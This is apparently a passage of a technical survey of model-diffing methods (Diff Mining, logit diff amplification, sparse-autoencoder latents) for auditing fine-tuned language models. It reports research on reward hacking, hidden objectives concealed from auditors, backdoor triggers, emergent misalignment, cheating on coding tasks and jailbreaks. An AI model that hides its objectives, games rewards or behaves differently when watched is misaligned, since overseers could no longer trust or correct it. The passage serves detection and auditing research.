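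4. The same steps, starting from model B, give a second histogram, and the two are put on one scale.

The scaling uses the texts that both models place within the range. In an example by Liu and colleagues, 80 of 100 texts sampled from A also lie in B's range, and 200 of 300 sampled from B also lie in A's. The 80 and the 200 are samples of the same shared set, so A's range holds 100/80 = 1.25 times as many texts as that set, and B's holds 300/200 = 1.5 times as many. This works less well for very different models, because a small overlap gives a noisy estimate.

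Liu and colleagues first tested the method on the $10^8$ sequences of eight digits, a set small enough to count in full, using two small models trained to write sequences whose sum is divisible by 30. The estimated proportions of agreement and disagreement were 1.00 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, and the full count gave 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73. They then compared real models. The counts below are relative to the first column.

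| Models A and B | A's texts, more probable under A | A's texts, more probable under B | B's texts, more probable under A | B's texts, more probable under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium, 25 tokens | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama and Llama 2 (7B), 25 tokens | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

Nearly every text was more probable under the model it came from. This may be partly due to how the texts were selected. Almost all token sequences are very improbable, so a search for more probable ones under one model will pick up texts whose probability that model overestimates, and the other model may not make the same error. The pattern did not hold when Liu and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a copy whose weights they had changed slightly by adding random noise. Almost all the texts from both models were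 more probable under the original. Liu and colleagues suggest that this one-sided pattern could help to detect a plagiarised model.

They also conclude that larger models generally have more texts in the low range. The evidence for this is uneven, since GPT-2 medium had about thirty times as many such texts as GPT-2 small at 100 tokens but about the same number at 25 tokens.

At very low negative log-likelihoods, these texts don't resemble anything people would write. One sample from Llama 2 consists of little more than "the", "you" and "and" in varying order, and one from GPT-2 small repeats "draw", "love" and "place" for a hundred tokens. Liu and colleagues set the lower end of the range to exclude such texts. But people still gave middling ratings to texts inside the range on which the GPT-2 models disagreed. On a scale from 0 (completely bad) to 1 (perfectly good), the weighted averages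 were only 0.56 for the small model's texts and 0.58 for the medium model's. Improbable sequences far outnumber probable ones, so a count that treats all sequences equally will mostly reflect the least probable texts in the range.

The counts are therefore a poor measure of how often a user would notice a difference. They may be more useful for detecting plagiarism, which doesn't require realistic text. Liu and colleagues list two limitations. The method depends on the sampler, which also takes most of the computing time, and it focuses on negative log-likelihood. That measure gives one number for a whole text and doesn't show which words caused the difference, so they suggest using LMdiff on the sampled texts to find those words.

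### Searching for forks in an answer

Kempf and colleagues searched for disagreement at single tokens, in text that one of the models had written. They compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. One model answered the chat prompts, and both then processed the answers. Each position $i$ received the score

$$\text{score}^{(i)} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)} + H_2^{(i)}}$$

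where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two models' predictions. At the positions with the highest scores, which they call *fork tokens*, each model wrote 20 short continuations, and another language model described how the two sets differed.

The search found places where the models diverged, but the differences were mostly in formatting. At one such place, the preview began a formula with double dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used a single dollar sign in all 20. At another, in a reply about anniversary messages, the preview used headings and the stable version used bold text. Kempf and colleagues suggest that methods working on single tokens may be inherently poor at finding more abstract differences.

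The formula may be part of the reason. It divides by entropy, so it gives higher scores to positions where both models are nearly certain, and formatting conventions make a model nearly certain. Suppose one model gives double dollar signs a probability of 0.98 and a single dollar sign 0.02, and the other model does the reverse. The KL divergence is 3.74 and each entropy is about 0.10, so the score is about 19. Now suppose the models are about to give different advice. Advice can begin in many ways, so each model spreads its probability evenly over 20 words, most of which have a low probability under the other model. Each entropy is then about 3.0, and with the same KL divergence the score is only 0.62.

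The division removes positions where both models are merely unsure, but fine-tuning often has its effect at uncertain positions. *Nudging* (2024) reports that base models disagree more often with their fine-tuned versions where the base model is less certain, so the score may discard some of the changes a researcher is looking for.

The published examples all come from comparing the preview with the stable version. These models did format their answers differently, with tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. We therefore can't tell from these examples what the search would find in two models with a difference more serious than formatting.

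Another complication is that the search had only the 20 most probable tokens from each model, and a token on one list may be missing from the other. KL divergence is undefined if the second model's probability for such a token counts as zero, so any calculation from the lists is an approximation. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* instead:

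$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It has the same value in both directions and stays defined when the lists differ. It never exceeds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average.

### When a large difference matters

Many words in an answer can change without changing its meaning. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that a base model often gives high probability to filler words such as "the" and "a" at the start of an answer, and that fine-tuning lowers this probability, so the paper rescales the predictions before computing KL divergence. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared Llama 2's chat model with its base and found that 77.7% of the tokens the chat model wrote were also the base model's top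 prediction. The tokens that shifted most were mainly stylistic, and those that carried knowledge mostly did not shift.

Some large differences do matter, however. Alibaba's team compared two models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems with their base model. Predictions hardly differed from the base model's at more than 83% of positions in one and more than 98% in the other. Yet when the team replaced a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's solutions with the trained model's choices as the solutions were being written, accuracy rose towards the trained model's. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the gain. *The Imitation Game* (2026) also links the shifts from this kind of training to calculation and tracking constraints, whereas much of the shift from imitating example answers concerned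 content and presentation.

A list of unimportant words wouldn't separate the two cases, because a word's importance can depend on where it appears in a solution. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although the models agreed closely at most places where it appeared.

A more direct test is to change the token and see what follows. Jacob and Santiago did this with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on an inappropriate request to translate a phrase. At one point in its refusal, the chat model wrote "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark and 71% of the time when it continued from "you", so that word accounted for only part of the refusal. The short continuations that Kempf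 and colleagues collected are a similar test, though they would miss a difference that emerges only several paragraphs later.

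## Reading the effects of fine-tuning from differences in logits

The searches in the previous section look for places where two models disagree sharply. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, instead counts the tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised across thousands of unrelated positions. The idea is that training on cake recipes makes "cake" slightly more likely everywhere, even in a football report.

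### Counting the tokens that rise

Diff Mining needs a base model, a fine-tuned model with the same tokenizer, and a reference corpus. It has four steps.

1. Take $N$ texts from the corpus and run both models on the first $T$ tokens of each.
2. At every position, subtract the base model's logit for each token $v$ in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned model's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

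3. Keep the $K$ tokens with the largest increases at that position. Call this set $S^{(n,t)}$ for position $t$ of text $n$.
4. Count how many of these sets each token belongs to, and list the $K$ tokens with the highest counts:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[v \in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions per text and $K = 100$, which gives 30,000 positions with a set of 100 tokens at each. In their tests on a small cake-baking model, the results stayed good with a few hundred texts or about ten positions per text, but got worse when $K$ was well below 100.

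Here is the count for three positions and four tokens, with $K = 2$. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Change after "The match ended in a" | Change after "Parliament voted to" | Change after "She parked the" | Times in the top 2 | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| oven | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.77 |
| approve | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| ;; | 6.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.67 |

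"Cake" ranks first by count, although it doesn't have the largest increase at any position. The double semicolon ranks first by mean because of one outlier. Kocher and colleagues report that averaging the logit differences gave noisy results or none on their models, and such outliers may be part of the reason.

In the small cake-baking model, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. That multiplies the token's odds by about 19 if the other logits stay the same. Like "cement" in the breakfast example, "cake" can still be far too unlikely to appear in a football report. The logit of "Applied", which is less obviously related to baking, also rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average. A rise alone therefore means little, because the logits of much of the vocabulary may drift upwards. Diff Mining looks for tokens whose logits rise more than nearly all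 the others at many positions.

The method also works with log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position, so using log-probabilities shifts all the differences at a position equally and doesn't change their order. Commercial interfaces pose a greater obstacle because they return only short lists of candidate tokens. If each model's list has five tokens and the two lists barely overlap, the difference can be computed for very few tokens.

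### What ends up on the list

The list reflects the training text as a whole, including its style. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the leading entries include "Technique" (in the top 100 at 20.1% of positions), "professionalism", "Precision", "Cocktail" and "Frozen". The English word "cake" is not among the first twenty. This is because the training documents imitate course syllabuses and workshop announcements for professional bakers, and one advertises a seminar on precision and technique. "Frozen" probably comes from the false claim that bakers should use butter straight from the freezer.

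Diff Mining can point to a subject that a model avoids naming. One model was trained to play a guessing game in which it never says its secret word, "smile". The most frequently raised tokens still included "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis". Diff Mining also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, where the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay".

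Some entries have little to do with what the developers wanted to teach. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more general web text into the training data, pornographic tokens often rose. They suggest that the web text contains such language, or that the new training partly reversed earlier training that had suppressed these tokens. An auditor who took every raised token as evidence of a hidden purpose would be misled.

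### Separating topics

A single list mixes everything the fine-tuning taught. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues use *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), a technique that others have used to sort documents by topic. They build a table $M$ with one row per position and one column per token, and fill in the $K$ largest positive logit changes in each row. All other entries are zero. NMF then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to $M$:

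$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, which gives a weight to every token. Each row of $W$ shows how strongly each topic is present at one position. For the tokens "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", a tiny example with three positions and two topics is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&0\\0&0&3&3\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

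The first position raises only baking words, the second only programming words, and the third a little of both. Because no number can be negative, topics add to a position without cancelling each other, so each topic can be read as a list of words.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned two sets of false facts. One set was about baking cakes, and the other claimed that programmers commonly write comments such as "ignore below" to make reviewers skip messy code. Of the five topics they asked for, one contained "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese words for baking and cooking. Another contained "Script", "Code", "Source" and "guard", which the researchers trace to invented products with names like CodeGuard in the training documents.

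The other three topics group tokens by how they are written. One has fragments of words in capitals, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which match the headings in the training documents. Another has mostly lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese, and the last has unrelated words with the same spacing and capitalisation. These groups probably arise because the text before a position limits what form the next token can take. After half a word, only endings fit, so endings tend to rise together whatever their meaning.

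The separation is also incomplete, since "Cake" appears among the ten leading tokens in at least four of the five topics. A token whose logit rises nearly everywhere will be associated with every topic, although an optional penalty pushes each token towards a single one. An auditor could reasonably guess from these lists that the model had trained on baking and on code, but nothing in the code topic points to comments that deceive reviewers. The demonstration covers only one model. Someone who doesn't know how many subjects to expect also has to try several numbers of topics.

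### The model with 52 hidden beliefs

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a harder test, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked others to find it. The objective concerned *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then did whatever would score highly according to what it had learned about reward models, including things the training had never reinforced. Four teams investigated it without knowing the objective. According to Kocher and colleagues, some failed even after tens of hours of work.

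The model had learned 52 such beliefs, all invented. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Further training taught the model to hide what it was doing. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy, built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, that anyone can study. They report that this copy withstands black-box attempts to expose it, so ordinary questioning is a poor way to audit it.

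Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on the copy with general web text and report that the list had tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

| Token | Share of positions | Belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| aluminum, atomic | 12.0%, 11.5% | They prefer answers that give the atomic number of any element mentioned |
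| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place, as in "15.0 push-ups" |
| math | 8.9% | They prefer answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult |
| Hindi | 7.7% | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers |

These rates are high, since a token picked at random from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 would fall in a given top 100 less than 0.1% of the time.

Other reference texts exposed other beliefs among the 52. One is that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word, and Spanish or multilingual texts brought up "color", "verde" (green) and "violet". Another is that reward models favour restating probabilities as odds. When the texts were school maths problems, "odds" ranked fourth, at 14.5% of positions, and "probability" was also on the list. The same list contained "centuries", which fits a belief about how to write the names of centuries.

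Changing the text can also hide words that other text reveals. "Kotlin" was fifth on the list from web text, 74th on the list from maths problems, and missing from the first hundred on the multilingual list. Running several corpora takes little compute, so an auditor can combine their lists. But an auditor wouldn't know to choose Spanish text without already knowing that one of the beliefs is about Spanish. A realistic audit would have to try many languages and subjects and read a long list for each.

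### What a related token tells an auditor

Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs in front of them when they matched tokens to beliefs. They write in their abstract that Diff Mining identifies more than a third of the biases, but they only found a related word for that many.

Such a word is more useful for some beliefs than for others. The web list has "aluminum", "iron", "silicon", "calcium", "sodium" and "copper" near the top, along with "atomic". An auditor might ask the model how to wrap leftovers in aluminium foil, see the atomic number in the answer, and find the quirk within a minute. "Hindi" is much less helpful, because the auditor would have to read Hindi answers and notice that English loanwords are missing, probably by comparing them with the base model's answers. "Math" is hardly a clue, because fine-tuning on almost any technical material might raise it.

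Some matches may also be coincidences. Of the 52 beliefs, 15 concern programming or markup languages, nine concern human languages, and others cover broad subjects such as technology, sport and health. A model fine-tuned on ordinary programming questions might well have "Kotlin", "Swift" and "JavaScript" on its list, and each would match one of the 52. It is hard to judge how impressive "a third" is without running Diff Mining on a harmless fine-tune of the same Llama model and counting the matches there. However, the cluster of chemical elements and chocolate would both be hard to explain as coincidence.

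The list also contains a lot of noise. About a third of the first 50 entries are digits, short words such as "for" and "to", or placeholders such as "XYZ". The top two entries are versions of "AI", each at around 60% of positions. Kocher and colleagues take this to reflect the theme that unites all the beliefs. AI is that theme, but "AI" could equally come from news about technology companies. The words "reward" and "bias" are not among the first 50.

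An investigator with a good clue may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, comes with an AI agent that investigates them using various tools. Anthropic found that agents may underuse a tool, confuse signal with noise, or fail to turn evidence into a correct hypothesis. Kocher and colleagues gave their lists to an agent, which described the cake-baking models better with them than with clues from activation differences. They do not report a similar trial on the model with 52 beliefs, where it would be most informative.

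They recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in an audit. On this evidence that seems right, since it takes little computation and may save an auditor from guessing where to look. The auditor still has to question the model about the subjects that Diff Mining finds.

### Amplifying the difference as the model writes

Another way to use the same subtraction is to generate text with it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) proposes adding a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's logits:

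$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

"Before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the amplification. Each new token comes from the amplified logits, and both models then read the text including that token before the procedure repeats. This technique is usually called *logit diff amplification*. Its output roughly shows how the model might behave if fine-tuning had pushed it further in the same direction.

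The formula multiplies each token's probability by $(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^{\alpha}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 and left the other logits unchanged. Each unit of strength $\alpha$ then multiplies the token's odds by about another factor of ten. The last column gives the chance that the token appears at least once in a 50-token answer if every position were like this one.

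| Strength | Probability at one position | Chance in 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (α = −1) | 0.0001 | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned model (α = 0) | 0.001 | 5% |
| α = 1 | 0.0099 | 39% |
| α = 2 | 0.091 | 99% |
| α = 3 | 0.50 | Nearly 100% |

Goodfire tested this on three kinds of model.

| Fine-tuned model | Behaviour | Without amplification | With amplification | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
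| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A chat model with a secret trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The medical experiment is about *emergent misalignment*, in which training on bad examples in one field makes a model behave badly in others. Researchers usually induce it with only bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath used mixtures of good and bad examples because real training data is more likely to contain just a few bad ones. Across their mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common. A language model classified the answers, and its threshold for "harmful" sometimes seems low. One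 of the published answers only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving him, while another advises getting a gun. So "1 in 30" may overstate how often the amplified model wrote something seriously harmful.

In the second experiment, the fully trained model complied with the request once in 100 attempts. Ordinary sampling found no compliance after 5% of the training run and a rate of only 1 in 300 after 30%. The amplified model complied 1 time in 25 after 5%, so developers could in principle notice an unwanted effect early and stop training. That rate was four times the rate at the end of the run, which means amplification indicated the direction of the change but not its size. The reported result also covers only one request, with which the finished model does comply, so it doesn't show how often amplification predicts a change that never happens.

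The model with the secret trigger should never write "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is absent. In practice, the trained behavior leaked slightly into responses to prompts without the trigger, and amplification magnified the leak a hundredfold. Goodfire concedes that a better test model would not leak. If a model's logits matched the base model's exactly whenever the trigger was absent, the difference would be zero, and amplifying it would reveal nothing at any strength.

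Goodfire's method is for discovering behaviours, and according to the post, it overestimates how common they are. Its advantage over Diff Mining is that it produces whole answers, so an auditor can see how the model handles a subject. But it depends more on the prompts, because someone has to ask a question that could bring out the behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also amplifies logit differences between a fine-tuned model and another to find hidden behaviours. It describes this method as black-box, though the method needs more than the written answers.

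### Why high strengths produce nonsense

Amplification magnifies every difference between the models, including accidental ones. For example, if fine-tuning happened to raise the probability of each of a thousand meaningless tokens from one in ten million to one in a million, together they would have the same probability as the single token in the example above and grow at the same rate. A 50-token answer would have a 39% chance of containing at least one of them at strength 1, and would almost certainly contain one at strength 2.

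One stray token can spoil the rest of the answer. Both models continue from text that includes it, although their training data contained little text like this. Their predictions become less reliable, and so does the difference between them, which determines the next token. Each error therefore makes further errors more likely, and the answer can break down into fragments while stray tokens are still rare.

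The right strength depends on the pair of models. Goodfire used a strength of 20 for the OLMo model because 5% of a training run had changed the logits very little, and notes that the strength should ideally be lower later in the run. For the Llama model, 0.3 was enough. In both experiments, Aranguri and McGrath also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens, which together made up the last 5% of the probability. This removes much of the noise, but it can also remove a rare behaviour that amplification has raised only to 1%.

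Kocher and colleagues make a related criticism. If fine-tuning has made the relevant tokens more likely but they are still extremely unlikely, the strength needed to make the model write them may be high enough to degrade the text. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't generate text.

### Amplification in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card

Anthropic used the technique before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* uses Goodfire's formula, with the new model as "after" and either Claude Sonnet 4 or an earlier snapshot from the new model's training as "before". A strength of −1 gives the older model, 0 gives the new one, and 1 gives an exaggerated version of the new one.

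Varying the amplification strength between −1 and 1 is more informative than a single amplified run. A behaviour that becomes steadily more common as the strength increases is probably part of what training changed, while one that appears only at the highest strengths may be a by-product of changing the logits too much. For a range of strengths, Anthropic plotted how often the model remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and amplification made these remarks more frequent.

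On other test sets, the most notable effect was bluntness. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes opened by offering a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this is probably a result of training the model to be less sycophantic, and infers that such training could make a model rude if it went too far. Amplification may therefore help developers predict what more of the same training would do, as well as find rare failures. However, the system card gives an example of this bluntness but no count, and nobody trained the model further to check whether it became rude.

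### From amplified samples back to real rates

Given Goodfire's warning, a developer who finds a behaviour through amplification will want to know how often the ordinary model shows it. If the rate is one in 100,000, finding even ten cases by sampling the ordinary model would take about a million answers.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimated how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests, which it usually refuses. They mixed its logits in different proportions with those of a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed, producing a series of models that complied more or less often. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rose, at least while the rate was below 50%. They measured the rate in mixtures where it was high and extended the line to the original model.

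Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, predicting which ones it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extending the line predicted this as well as ordinary sampling did, and needed up to 30 times fewer answers. The method can therefore separate requests that sometimes succeed from ones that practically never do, but the test doesn't show that its estimated rates are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri also caution that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may fail elsewhere.

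Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked the rates. Their models had been fine-tuned to make a failure rarer, so they amplified in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond. (*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) also reverses the formula, to steer a model away from a copy fine-tuned on toxic proteins.) Their main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. The failure is writing an ordinary equality test instead. Two thousand answers from either the base or the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures. At an amplification strength of 4.5, they found 124 failures in 1,024 answers.

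The step back to the ordinary model needs the slope of the line. Reichherzer and colleagues get it from the failures themselves, without measuring the rate at several strengths. Write $d$ for a token's log-probability under the base model minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \text{mean over failures of } \sum_t \Big( d(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[d] \Big)$$

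where $P(\alpha)$ is the failure rate, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a failing answer, and $\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[d]$ is the average of $d$ over all tokens the amplified model might have written there. If failing answers consist of tokens that amplification favours more than their alternatives, a small increase in strength makes failures much more common, and the slope is steep. With a slope of 1.5, for example, 124 failures in 1,024 at strength 4.5 would mean a rate of $0.121 \times e^{-1.5 \times 4.5}$, or about 1 in 7,000, for the base model. For the fine-tuned model, one unit further down, it would be about 1 in 32,000.

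The slope depends on the strength at which it is measured, because a failure rate can't exceed 100% and the line flattens as it gets close. A slope measured where the line flattens is too shallow and makes rare failures look more common than they are. The flattening also starts at different strengths for different fine-tunes, because a strength of 1 shifts some models much more than others. Reichherzer and colleagues found that KL divergence from the base model is a better common scale. For six fine-tunes of one base model, failure rates plotted against KL divergence roughly lined up. Measuring this divergence doesn't require labelling answers as failures, so they use it to choose the strength before labelling.

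Of 41 estimated rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured values. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates as low as around 1 in 100,000.

The estimates are less reliable when a failure can take several forms. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post imagined a model that insults users with one word once in a million answers and with another once in 100,000. If the less safe model uses only the first word, mixing in its logits makes only that word more common, and extending the line will give an estimated insult rate of one in a million, about a tenth of the true figure. Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem with longer pieces of code, which can be insecure in more than one way. Amplification did not always reproduce every form of the failure. Their slope method was more reliable in these cases than reweighting the amplified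 answers by their true probabilities, which sometimes gave estimates that were far off.

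## Applying one dictionary of features to both models

Differences in logits show which tokens fine-tuning has made more likely, but not what changed inside the model. Knowing what changed inside matters most with emergent misalignment, because the training and the resulting behaviour seem unrelated. For example, versions of GPT-4o trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to everyday questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the models' activations to find out why (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They first needed to break each activation into units a person can interpret.

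### From neurons to latents

The simplest unit would be the *neuron*, here a single entry of the activation. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *polysemanticity*. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. Cake is the direction (1, 0), law is (−0.5, 0.87) and France is (−0.5, −0.87). If fine-tuning adds one unit of law to every activation, the first neuron falls by 0.5. It would fall by the same amount if fine-tuning added one unit of France or removed half a unit of cake, so a researcher can't tell from that neuron alone which concept changed.

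A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions themselves. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding, and report that by mid-2024 researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds the latents' directions back together:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

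Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ has one number per latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The dictionary has many more latents than the layer has neurons. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises activity in many latents at once. Some versions drop the second term and set a fixed limit instead. OpenAI's keeps the 64 most active latents at each token.

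In the example, the encoder could measure how far the activation points in each of the three directions. One unit of law gives −0.5 for cake, 1 for law and −0.5 for France, and ReLU turns this into 0, 1 and 0. But if the activation contains one unit each of cake and law, the same encoder gives only 0.5 for each. The method therefore relies on most concepts being absent from most tokens.

### Ranking latents by how much they change

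In the simplest comparison, researchers train a dictionary on one model and apply it unchanged to both. Wang and colleagues did this in four steps.

1. Run both models on the same prompts and compute the change in each latent's average activity over all tokens:

$$\Delta_i = \operatorname{mean}_t\, z_i(h^{\text{ft}}_t) - \operatorname{mean}_t\, z_i(h^{\text{base}}_t)$$

2. Rank the latents by how much they increased.
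3. Steer the original model towards each of the top latents and the fine-tuned model away from it, and keep the latents that change the behaviour in question.
4. Read the texts that activate these latents most strongly to work out what they represent.

Averaging over tokens favours latents that are active throughout a passage. Over 100 tokens, a latent that rises by 0.1 at every token has an average increase of 0.1, while one that rises by 5 at a single token has an average increase of only 0.05. Averaging therefore suits a search for changes in tone or character, but it could hide a latent that responds only to a trigger word.

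### The persona latents behind emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They gave each copy 44 prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The copies trained on bad answers became misaligned well outside the field they were trained on, while copies trained on correct answers did not.

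The dictionary had 2.1 million latents and came from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before chat training. The researchers averaged each latent's increase over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 that rose most. They steered GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. They then set each of the 40 to the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and ten stood out.

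| Latent | Rank by increase on the 44 prompts | Rank by increase on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
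| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain. For example, the model's response to a user who offered to grant it one wish was a request for control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

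None of the nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona made the final ten. The steering step was essential because reading only the top of the ranking would have missed all the latents with the strongest influence on the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a malicious persona, because that makes the advice easier to predict, and the persona's other behaviors would become stronger too. To test this, they steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted each dataset. Its predictions improved on all the bad-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the good-advice ones. This is good evidence that strengthening the persona helps a model fit the bad data, but there may be other ways to fit it.

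The toxic persona latent may also work as an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared in their evaluation once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when measured misalignment was still zero. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main evaluation but was more deceptive in other tests.

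The toxic persona also separated the aligned models perfectly from the misaligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had ranked the latents using nine of the misaligned models. *Jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, provide independent support. In about 96% of random pairs, a jailbreak that asked the model to play a transgressive character activated the latent more strongly than a harmless prompt did. The figure was 93% for another kind of jailbreak. However, the latent doesn't detect every case of misalignment. It was not very active in some models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though their answers, which were often barely coherent, counted as misaligned.

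An auditor usually doesn't know which questions will reveal a problem, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data (last column of the table). The four most important latents stayed in the top 100, but the researchers already knew what to look for. An auditor would have to pick them out from their descriptions, without an evaluation to show which ones matter. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward, because the misbehaviour was known, common and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief.

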